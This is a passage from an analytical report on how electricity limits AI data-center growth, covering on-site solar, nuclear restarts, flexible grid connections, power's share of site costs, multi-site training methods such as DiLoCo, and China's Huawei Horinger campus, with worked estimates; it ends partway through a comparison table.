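Solar panels need no turbines or fuel, and a plant that supplies only its own data center can avoid the grid queue. The difficulty is scale. In the first half of 2026, solar plants in PJM produced on average 21.4% of what they would at full output. To supply a steady gigawatt at that rate, a developer would need

1 GW ÷ 0.214 ≈ 4.7 GW of panels,

and somewhat more to make up for losses in the batteries. Getting through 14 hours without useful sunlight would take 14 GWh of storage, or the equivalent of three and a half 1 GW batteries that each run for four hours. Winter and cloudy weeks would require still more, or gas turbines as a backup. A site in the southwestern desert would need fewer panels, but it would still have to store power for the night.

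Technology companies have mostly bought solar and wind power through contracts with plants elsewhere. They signed about 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA. These contracts help pay for new plants, but both the plants and the data center still have to wait for grid connections. Solar with storage can already reduce the fuel use of an on-site gas plant, but powering a gigawatt site with it alone would be a far larger construction project than installing gas turbines.

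### Nuclear power

Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest way to get more nuclear power, because the plant and its transmission lines already exist. By the end of 2025, owners had announced plans to restart three in the United States: Palisades in Michigan (about 800 MW), Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW), and Duane Arnold in Iowa (615 MW). Microsoft agreed to buy power from the Three Mile Island unit for 20 years, and Google signed a similar contract for Duane Arnold. Together the three would supply about 2.25 GW, enough for two sites the size of Stargate Abilene. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

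Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, could in principle supply far more. Data center operators had agreements with projects totaling 45 GW by the IEA's 2026 report, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. But these agreements are conditional, and the developers still have to license, finance and build the reactors. The IEA says only that demand from AI could speed up the reactors' commercialization. The reactors are unlikely to relieve the shortage much before 2030.

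Simon Irish, chief executive of the reactor company Terrestrial Energy, writes in *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* (2026) that no single option, including reactors, is fast, firm and large enough to close the gap between electricity supply and AI's demand. He considers flexible demand, transmission and "uprates", which raise the output of existing plants, worth the money however much demand grows.

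### Flexible load and the 76 GW estimate

Data centers could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power at peak times. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University that cutting data centers' annual electricity use by 0.25% in this way would free 76 GW of capacity on the US grid, close to what they might need in 2030.

Such a small cut can free so much because the grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours a year. Take a region that can serve 100 GW and whose demand exceeds 90 GW for 40 hours a year. Data centers that draw a constant 10 GW could run without limits for the other 8,720 hours. During those 40 hours they would have to cut between zero and 10 GW, or 5 GW on average. Over the year they would give up

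(40 hours × 5 GW) ÷ (8,760 hours × 10 GW) ≈ 0.23%

of their electricity. The Duke researchers did this kind of calculation for real demand in 22 regions and added up the results. A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours a year at zero power, or 44 hours at half power. They found that the average interruption would last 1.7 hours.

Ostrovsky objects that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Training needs high, steady power, and an operator that serves customers can't simply switch off when those customers are busiest. Losing 22 hours of computing a year would be trivial compared with a delay of several years. But unless the operator can reliably cut its power use at short notice, in a heat wave that may last for days, the grid still needs a power plant in reserve. Batteries or backup generators would let the site keep computing during most interruptions, though diesel generators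 would add to air pollution.

More seriously, the estimate covers whole regions and leaves out the limits of individual transmission lines. A region can have 5 GW to spare while the substation next to a proposed data center has none. Flexibility doesn't shorten the wait for transformers either. If electric cars, heating and factories use some of the headroom first, data centers will also have to cut their power for more hours each year. The 76 GW figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what a 0.25% cut could free than as capacity developers can reserve today.

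The rules have also been a barrier, though they are starting to change. Gillett complains that grid operators' studies give no credit to projects willing to cover their own needs for short periods. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has approved an interruptible service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States. FERC has also told the other grid operators under its jurisdiction to consider something similar. Of all the ways around the delay, interruptible connections have the most potential before 2030 because they use existing power plants and lines. But they have hardly any record yet at gigawatt scale, and FERC has yet to rule on the latest plan in PJM, where the documented shortage is worst.

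## How much does electricity cost beside chips?

Electricity makes up about 8% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt AI data center. Nearly all the rest goes to chips, networks and buildings. Leaving the finished site idle for a month wastes almost as much money as a year of electricity costs, so a developer can afford to pay well above the grid price for power that arrives sooner.

### The yearly bill for a gigawatt

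Suppose a site draws one gigawatt all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), close to the industrial rates in Texas and Georgia. Its electricity costs

1 GW × 8,760 hours × $60 per MWh ≈ $0.53 billion a year.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. About two thirds of that buys servers and network equipment. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $6 billion a year, so electricity's share is

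0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 6) ≈ 8%.

The result is nearly the same for Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings opened around November 1, 2026, and that the whole site cost $31.2 billion. Electricity for Abilene's 1.15 GW at full load would cost $0.6 billion a year, or 9% of the total yearly cost.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Electricity per year | Capital per year | Electricity's share |
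|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh, full load, five years | $0.53 billion | $6 billion | 8% |
| Average load of 70% | $0.37 billion | $6 billion | 6% |
| $117 per MWh, PJM's wholesale price in 2026 | $1.02 billion | $6 billion | 15% |
| $180 per MWh, three times the starting price | $1.58 billion | $6 billion | 21% |
| Three-year lifetime | $0.53 billion | $10 billion | 5% |
| Seven-year lifetime | $0.53 billion | $4.3 billion | 11% |

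The 46% jump in PJM's wholesale price, which caused trouble for households, would raise this site's yearly cost by only about 5%.

These sums leave out interest and write off the buildings as fast as the chips. Epoch AI has a fuller model of a site with 1 GW of IT power and GB200 racks. It includes the cost of capital, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water, and comes to $8.5 billion a year. The site pays 8.34 cents per kWh, runs at 71% of capacity and uses 14% extra power for cooling and losses:

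1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total.

If the IT equipment lasts three years, the total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 5%. If it lasts seven years, the total is $7 billion and the share is 8%.

Staff and upkeep add little to the yearly cost. Epoch AI's model converts purchase prices into yearly costs at a rate of 24% for servers and 13% for buildings. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the price of a gigawatt of IT power at $26 billion for servers and $12 billion for buildings, which works out to $7.8 billion a year at those rates. Electricity brings the sum to $8.4 billion, which leaves little for other costs, though the two sets of prices may not match exactly.

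The brokerage Bernstein also calls labor costs negligible, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, published on Investing.com. Its figure of 8–10 people for a 20 GW complex can't be right, but even 1,000 employees costing $150,000 each would add less than 2% to Epoch AI's total. Bernstein estimates that electricity costs $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate, mainly because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kWh.

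Electricity is a small share of the budget, but the budget is so large that companies still have good reason to bargain over rates. For a site that draws a steady gigawatt, a difference of one cent per kWh changes the annual bill by $88 million.

### What an idle month costs

A site that costs $6 billion a year in capital loses

$6 billion ÷ 12 = $0.5 billion

for each month that it stands finished without power. Paying double for electricity over the whole five years would cost an extra $2.6 billion, about as much as five idle months.

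Developers pay more to save time. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and Epoch AI thinks such choices probably save time but raise the cost. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) cites examples of small turbines derived from jet engines that cost over 50% more than larger, more efficient gas plants. AI companies buy them because they are faster to install.

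The $0.5 billion is wasted only if the developer has already bought the chips and has nowhere else to run them. A developer that expects the delay can order chips later or send them to another site. It then loses the profit it would have made, which could be more or less than the cost of the idle capital.

### The value of speed

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of powering a data center across the continental United States, counting the cost of delay. Its main example is a training site with 100,000 H100s, which needs a power system of about 131 MW. The site can connect to the grid, burn gas on site with diesel as a backup, or run on solar panels and batteries. The off-grid systems must meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of hours.

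One solar design converts the panels' direct current (DC) to alternating current (AC), the form ordinary power plants supply. The other distributes DC all the way to the servers, which run on DC. This avoids inverters and some conversion losses, so fewer panels and batteries can supply the same load. The DC design is 18% cheaper on average, a saving of 9 cents per kWh.

Off-grid solar is still expensive. These are some of the costs per kWh, in 2022 dollars, before any allowance for delay:

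| Power source | Place | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Houston | $0.055 |
| Grid | Southeastern California | $0.185 |
| Solar and batteries, DC | West Texas | $0.27 |
| Solar and batteries, AC | West Texas | $0.33 |
| Solar and batteries | Dry site in Colorado | $0.21 |
| Solar and batteries | Foggy site in northern California | $0.61 |
| Gas, 10–20 MW plant | Eastern Colorado | $0.25–0.30 |

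The sites in Colorado and northern California get almost the same amount of sunlight in a year. Their costs differ nearly threefold because an off-grid system has to get through the longest cloudy spell, and northern California's worst five days are much darker.

Gas power gets much cheaper as sites get larger. In eastern Colorado, it costs the same as DC solar at about 30 MW and less at larger sites. On these costs alone, the grid is generally the cheapest option, and solar seldom is.

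Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing lost while the site waits for power:

adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of power + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered,

with everything discounted at 7% a year. They value a lost GPU-hour at $2.40, the rental price of an H100 in May 2025, because a company that couldn't get at least that much value from its chips should rent them out. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1 kWh an hour on average. Each kWh that costs 5.5 cents in Houston therefore supports $2.40 worth of computing.

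Applying their formula to 1 kW per GPU gives these approximate results for Texas:

| Option | Wait | Cost of power | Added by the wait | Adjusted cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar, West Texas | 2 years | $0.27 | $0.43 | $0.70 |
| Grid at the Houston price | 3 years | $0.055 | $0.67 | $0.73 |
| Grid at the same price | 5 years | $0.055 | $1.25 | $1.31 |

Waiting an extra year for a grid connection cancels out the grid's price advantage. Newkirk and colleagues find that DC solar has the lowest adjusted cost in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%, mostly where electricity is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas and Georgia. Gas almost never has the lowest adjusted cost, because they assume it takes four years to start running. If it takes three, gas has the lowest cost in 35% of locations, solar in about 55% and the grid in 9%.

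The same reasoning shows how reliable an off-grid site should be. Raising availability from 90% to 99% of hours saves computing worth about $0.20 per kWh, which justifies the extra panels and batteries in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Going beyond 99.9% isn't worth the cost in any of those zones on this basis.

The result depends most on the $2.40, which is the full rental price and so includes the cost of the chip. A company that can postpone buying its chips until power is available avoids much of that cost and loses only the profit. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar and the grid break even at $1.61 per GPU-hour in the median location, so if buying later reduced the loss by a third, the grid would be cheaper than solar in about half of the country. They argue that $2.40 is probably too low for a company training its own frontier models. That may be right for a lab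 in a close race, but nobody outside such a company can check.

Counting only idle capital also shrinks solar's lead. If a gigawatt site paid 27 cents per kWh instead of 6, it would spend $1.8 billion more a year, or $9.2 billion over five years. That is about 18 months of idle capital at $0.5 billion a month. Off-grid solar would then be worth its extra cost if the wait for the grid were five years, but not if it were three.

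The assumed waits are uncertain too. Newkirk and colleagues base the grid delays on records of new power plants because comparable data for large customers don't exist. They assume that solar takes 24 months everywhere and that developers can get the land without delay. The 4.7 GW of panels calculated above for PJM would cover almost 20,000 acres at their ratio of 4.17 acres per megawatt. Land prices hardly affect the result, but local opposition could change it if it delayed solar farms for longer than gas plants.

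Some of the equipment for the DC design isn't for sale yet, and nobody has tested a complete system above 100 MW. But the grid figures leave out new substations and lines, so they are too low for many large sites.

The comparison also leaves out options that developers use, such as combining solar with gas, renting turbines or accepting an interruptible grid connection. xAI had gas turbines running in 122 days, far sooner than the three or four years in the study. In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar. The study is therefore strong evidence that delay can cost more than electricity, but much weaker evidence that solar is the best way to avoid delay.

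### Electricity's share of training and running a model

Published estimates of energy's share of training costs are old. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, when that cost includes research staff pay. Companies have since twice replaced the chips those models ran on.

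Electricity's share is similar for Grok 4. At $2.40 each, the 246 million H100-hours reported by Epoch AI would cost about $590 million. The 310 GWh of electricity would cost $26 million at 8.34 cents per kWh, or 4% of the cost of the H100-hours. Staff and earlier experiments would add to the total cost, and the experiments would also add to the electricity bill.

Inference runs on the same kind of equipment, so electricity's share should be close to the 7% in Epoch AI's model of a whole site. At 0.15 Wh per 1,000-token answer, the electricity for Kimi K2.6 to write a million tokens costs a little over one cent. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, it costs 50 cents. The electricity for an agent task that uses 100 Wh costs less than a cent.

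### When the price would matter

Ostrovsky argues that companies prepared to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power. That holds as long as chips are expensive. If lower chipmaker margins or more competition cut the cost of servers and networks to a quarter of what it is now, the gigawatt site's capital cost would fall from $6 billion to $2.9 billion a year. Electricity at 6 cents would then make up 15% of the total, and off-grid solar at 27 cents would make up 45%. If the equipment and buildings also lasted ten years instead of five, electricity at 6 cents would make up 26%. Running more chips at lower voltage to save electricity would start to make sense.

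Once a company owns a chip, the purchase price no longer affects whether to keep it running. An H100 that uses 1 kWh an hour costs about 8 cents an hour to power at the average electricity price in Epoch AI's model, so it can earn a small fraction of $2.40 an hour and still cover its electricity. Owners are more likely to retire old chips to free up power for new ones that do more work per watt, in which case the size of the grid connection matters more than the price of electricity.

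Companies that rent out computing in a competitive market are less able to absorb higher electricity prices. Suppose a company rents out an H100 for $2.40 an hour and makes a 5% profit, or 12 cents. If its electricity price doubles from 6 to 12 cents per kWh and it can't raise its rental price, it loses half of that profit. A competitor with cheaper electricity could then undercut it, even though electricity is a small part of both companies' costs.

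High borrowing costs make it harder for an operator to get power sooner by building its own plant. Almost all the cost of an off-grid solar plant comes at the start, and Newkirk and colleagues find that its cost per kWh varies by 27–43% as the discount rate goes from 3% to 12%. Gas plants spread more of their cost over time as fuel, and a grid customer pays mostly as it uses electricity. An operator that borrows at high rates loses more from idle chips than a large technology company does, but it may still have to wait for the grid because it can't finance both the chips and a power plant.

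## Can one training run be spread over distant sites?

Sites thousands of kilometers apart can train one model together. Epoch AI estimates that with dedicated fiber between the sites, the run would take at most about 5% longer than at a single site. Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States over much slower links. But no company is known to have trained a frontier model across sites hundreds of kilometers apart. The largest single site has about six times the power that the largest known run needs.

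### Where the power is

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 could draw 4–16 GW. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, generates about 7 GW at full output. The highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

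Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Epoch AI listed 23 gas plants in the eastern United States that each have 300–800 MW to spare on average, or 10 GW in total. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of its potential output because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data center beside it would have to cut its power use at those times. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available, so the list shows only that spare capacity is common.

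Large customers face longer grid delays, and utilities also have a reason to prefer smaller ones. If an AI company goes bankrupt or needs less power than it planned, a utility can find another buyer for 300 MW more easily than for 5 GW.

### What the sites have to exchange

The simplest way to divide a run is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and each training step goes as follows:

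1. The sites divide a batch of text in proportion to their computing speed.
2. Each site runs its share through the model and calculates an update, which has one number for every parameter.
3. The sites exchange their updates and combine them into an average.
4. Each site applies the average to its copy, so all the copies are identical when the next step begins.

The result is essentially the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so model quality is not reduced. However, the sites must exchange a very large amount of data at every step.

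Take Llama 3.1 405B and two sites. At 16 bits per parameter, an update contains

4.05×10^11 parameters × 16 bits ≈ 6.5×10^12 bits, or 6.5 terabits.

Suppose each batch has 16 million tokens. Training on the 15.6 trillion tokens then takes 975,000 steps, or one every 8 seconds over Meta's 90 days. The table shows how long one update takes over links of different speeds, given in gigabits or terabits per second (Gbps or Tbps).

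| Link | Speed | Time per update | Compared with an 8-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbps | 11 minutes | 81 times as long |
| One wavelength of light in a 1,000 km fiber | 0.83 Tbps | 7.8 seconds | about the same |
| WhiteFiber's link between data centers 83 km apart | 136 Tbps | 0.05 seconds | 0.6% |
| Microsoft's network for AI sites | 400 Tbps | 0.02 seconds | 0.2% |

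The single wavelength comes from a simulation in Reddy's *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026). A pair of fibers can carry dozens of wavelengths. The WhiteFiber speed is a supplier's claim from WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). Microsoft's figure is from a speech quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. It is a maximum and may cover the whole network, so the link between two sites might have only part of that capacity. Distance matters much less than bandwidth, since a signal travels 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

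### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run would need if its data centers were built next to 23 gas plants. In this design, a 4,800 km ring of fiber connects the sites, which hold about 51,000 GB200 racks. In 100 days, they could train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would take 5×10^28 FLOP, about 50 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

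The length of a step depends on the batch. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but above a critical size, extra text hardly improves the update. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments to a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

number of steps: 2×10^15 tokens ÷ 1.1×10^9 tokens ≈ 1.8 million
time per step: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds
size of an update: 7.2×10^13 parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15×10^15 bits
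time to exchange it at 6,000 Tbps: 0.19 + 0.02 ≈ 0.22 seconds.

The 0.02 seconds is the signal's travel time around the ring. The sites split the update into pieces and pass them in both directions, with each site adding its own numbers. Each link carries only about one full update each way, however many sites take part. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, this would add less than 5 days to the run. The sites could reduce the delay by sending the update for some layers while still calculating the rest.

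The batch size is the weakest assumption. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of the size assumed here. If the critical batch size were 250 million tokens, a step would take 1.1 seconds and the exchange between sites would add about 20%, or 20 days, to the training time, unless the developer ran part of the exchange during computation or laid more fiber.

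Laying more fiber would be affordable. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the cable and $120 million for switches, or $410 million altogether, compared with about $240 billion for the data centers and racks. The estimate leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link has 120 fiber pairs with 64 wavelengths each, so the ring needs

120 × 64 × 2 ends × 23 links ≈ 350,000 transceivers.

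At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, over eight times as much as everything else in the network. The total would still be under 2% of the cost of the sites.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training runs across distant ones. Each long link adds a possible point of failure, and a developer would need permits and skilled workers in many places, plus permission to lay fiber across state lines. A single site can also run any future training method, including one that needs far more communication. Epoch AI expects developers to switch at around 10 GW, when they would link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

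### Synchronizing less often

A developer without such fiber can let the sites exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains alone for H steps and then sends the total change in its parameters:

change at a site = parameters at the start − parameters after H steps.

The sites average these changes and apply the average with momentum, so part of the movement from previous rounds carries over. Every site then continues from the same new model. With H = 500, the sites send 1/500 as much data as they would with data parallelism, and in the original experiments, model quality fell only slightly.

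Quality suffers because the copies drift apart while they train on different text, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same factor, matching a single site would take

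23 sites: 1.5^(log 23 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.8 times the compute
10,000 sites: 1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6 times the compute.

At that rate, DiLoCo would be a poor choice for the 10 GW design, because the developer would need 80% more computing to avoid buying a network that costs less than 2% of the project.

Newer versions of DiLoCo appear to lose less. Plain DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast link that sits idle most of the time. Streaming DiLoCo sends one fragment of the model at a time while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. A coordinator averages the fragments from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that has fallen behind catches up later.

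Douillard and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism on a 9-billion-parameter model, using eight separate groups of chips. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, against 67.8% for data parallelism, and 55.3% on image benchmarks, against 56.2%. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 198 Gbps of bandwidth with data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo.

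Part of that saving comes from sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, which raised the model's error by only 0.09%. With 2 bits, the error rose by 32%. Reddy similarly found that a tiny network trained to completion needed 5 bits. In the same study, 1 bit was enough for a small language model, but only in the early part of training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead reduces communication by replacing the exact average with approximate mixing between sites, and reports that its models learn about as well as with DiLoCo.

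Google has also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gbps (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). At 16 bits per parameter, a full update would take 38–96 seconds to send. One of its 24 fragments takes 1.6–4 seconds on average, short enough to send during normal training. The run was more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism on the same links, but Douillard and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

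A training run that sites can join and leave also suits unreliable power. In another test, four groups of chips trained a small model continuously and 12 more groups joined at intervals, to imitate computing that is available only at certain times of day. With the same total compute, the run finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for data parallelism. A data center with an interruptible grid connection could join a run in the same way. But all these models are tiny compared with a frontier model. The quality gap seems to shrink as models and training data grow, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

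Reinforcement learning is easier to spread than pretraining, because much of the work is generating answers. A site that only generates answers receives a new copy of the model every few steps and sends back text. If a GB200 rack generates 400,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, 1,000 racks send about 13 Gbps. Epoch AI's 10 GW design is all pretraining, so it is close to a worst case.

### Energy lost while sites wait

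Chips waiting for a distant site still draw power. Mehboob, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *PowerScale*, put the draw of a waiting GPU at 25–35% of its peak, citing a 2021 power model and not a measurement of current chips. Their own simulations, published in July 2026, assume 30% while a site sends data and 15% while it waits for others:

energy = computing power × (computing time + 0.30 × sending time + 0.15 × waiting time).

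PowerScale reduces the last two terms. Nearby sites average their updates first, so each group sends only one combined update over a long distance. Groups don't wait for one another, and they exchange updates less often as the model converges.

Mehboob and colleagues tested PowerScale by emulating 100 sites at distances of up to 10,000 miles. For a small image-recognition model, PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than a system in which every site reports to one coordinator in every round, and about 2.4 times less than an earlier method that chooses which sites take part. For a small text model, the savings were much smaller, at 1.65 and 1.15 times respectively.

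A well-connected frontier run has much less energy to save. In the 10 GW design, the chips wait at most 5% as long as they compute. Even at 35% of peak power, waiting adds only

0.05 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8%

to the energy used for computing. Hierarchies like PowerScale's matter most when links are so slow that sites spend much of their time waiting.

### Training over the internet

Some smaller companies want to go further and pool computers all over the internet. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that training DeepSeek-V3 this way with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years, because a home connection uploads only about 60 megabits a second. DiLoCo and shorter number formats make the approach practical for smaller models. When the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, its computers alternated between working alone for 38 minutes and exchanging updates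 for 7.

The largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, so the gap would close in about five years if both trends held. If frontier compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, as it did between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap would close in less than three years.

Epoch AI thinks such runs are technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that their organizers can gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have done 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4 took. Bitcoin's network is a more hopeful comparison because its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a gigawatt AI site capable of 3×10^27 FLOP. But bitcoin miners are paid, and a training network would have to offer something similar. Epoch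 AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

### What companies have disclosed

Google trained its first Gemini model at several sites, using data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips, according to *Multicluster training*. Google didn't disclose how many sites there were or how far apart, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. OpenAI's chief system architect says in a talk quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* that the company split GPT-4.5's training between clusters because no single one had enough computing power. These clusters may have been close together, since an OpenAI paper on power swings describes training jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid".

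In May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. This is the longest distance publicly tested with a large model.

Microsoft has built the most visible network for training across distant sites. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 with a direct link to other Fairwater sites, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The Wisconsin site is roughly 700 miles away, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a signal takes about 6 milliseconds to cover that distance. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company linked its sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and that it added over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. But it names no model that has trained across both sites, and the network also lets Microsoft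 move other AI work to wherever chips are free.

Microsoft's spending suggests that it takes the idea seriously. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. That is more than 20 times Epoch AI's cost estimate for the whole 10 GW network, though the fiber presumably carries other traffic too.

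The largest sites can easily host a final training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, so for now power alone doesn't force developers to split their final runs. The 400,000 chips planned for Astra's successor would fill almost all of Stargate Abilene. If OpenAI uses them all in one run, it will have to move its other work out of Abilene, find a larger site, or train in more than one place.

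## Would building in China, the Gulf or orbit relax the limit?

Building in China, the Gulf or orbit is unlikely to relax the power limit on frontier AI much before 2030. China has plenty of electricity but too few AI chips. It added ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, but its main chip designer, Huawei, makes less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia. The Gulf states have money and land, but Iranian missiles and drones hit data centers there in 2026. Satellites get almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection, but at recent launch prices, launching a gigawatt data center would cost about as much as building one on the ground.

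### China's new power plants

China added 543 GW of power capacity in 2025, according to government data reported in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

| Capacity added in 2025 | China | United States |
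|---|---|---|
| All sources | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Solar | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | under 6 GW |
| Coal, gas and oil, less closures | about 85 GW | 0.7 GW |

The American total includes 15 GW of batteries and leaves out rooftop solar. The Chinese figure in the last row follows from Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), which reports 6% growth to just over 1,500 GW. The American figure combines figures from Electrek (2026), including a 5.7 GW rise in gas and a 4.4 GW fall in coal.

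Solar panels reach their full capacity only around noon on clear days. Large US solar plants generated 290 TWh in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, from about 130 GW of panels on average over the year:

290 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 33 GW
33 GW ÷ 130 GW ≈ 25%.

The rate is lower in China. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47.3% of the country's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's output. China generates roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so its wind and solar plants averaged about 250 GW, or 15% of their capacity. At that rate, the 434 GW of wind and solar added in 2025 will deliver about 67 GW on average.

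That is still more than twice the 30 GW that all the world's AI chips could draw at the end of 2025. Most of it will go to factories, homes and vehicles. But even by the higher estimate, China's data centers use about 200 TWh a year, or 23 GW on average, and the wind and solar added in one year could supply almost three times that much. The new coal and gas plants can also run at night.

China's advantage is that a developer can get a lot of electricity without the delays common in the United States. The electricity is not especially cheap. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a price of $56 per MWh for some regions in 2025, close to industrial rates in Texas.

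### Huawei's site at Horinger

A Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much computing a Chinese company can get from that power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's computing capacity from satellite images.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They used Epoch AI's usual cooling-based method to estimate that the other four finished buildings together have 286 MW of IT power capacity. Cooling fans at three of these buildings appeared in images as blurred, colored "ghosts", which showed that they were turning. Cottier and Bye expected the fourth building to open in December.

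They then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger's capacity was 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building would bring it back to about 7%. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though their search could have missed some.

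Horinger also gets less computing from each watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of IT power for the chips now running, allowing for racks that are only about 76% occupied. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW in August 2026. Dividing computing by power gives

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 MW ≈ 480 H100-equivalents per MW
Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 MW ≈ 1,180 H100-equivalents per MW.

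Huawei's site therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same work. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found a similar gap of 2.6 times between Huawei's 910C system and Nvidia's GB200 rack.

The gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or only about 270 H100-equivalents per MW. The building will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, whose strengths may lie in memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

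### Can plentiful power make up for weaker chips?

Tom's Hardware argues that Huawei's approach suits a country where "energy is abundant, but advanced silicon is constrained". To test this, suppose a Chinese company wanted to match Colossus 2 using Ascend 910Cs at Horinger's efficiency.

| | Colossus 2 | Same capacity with Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 | 1,475,000 |
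| Chips | about 590,000 | 1.94 million |
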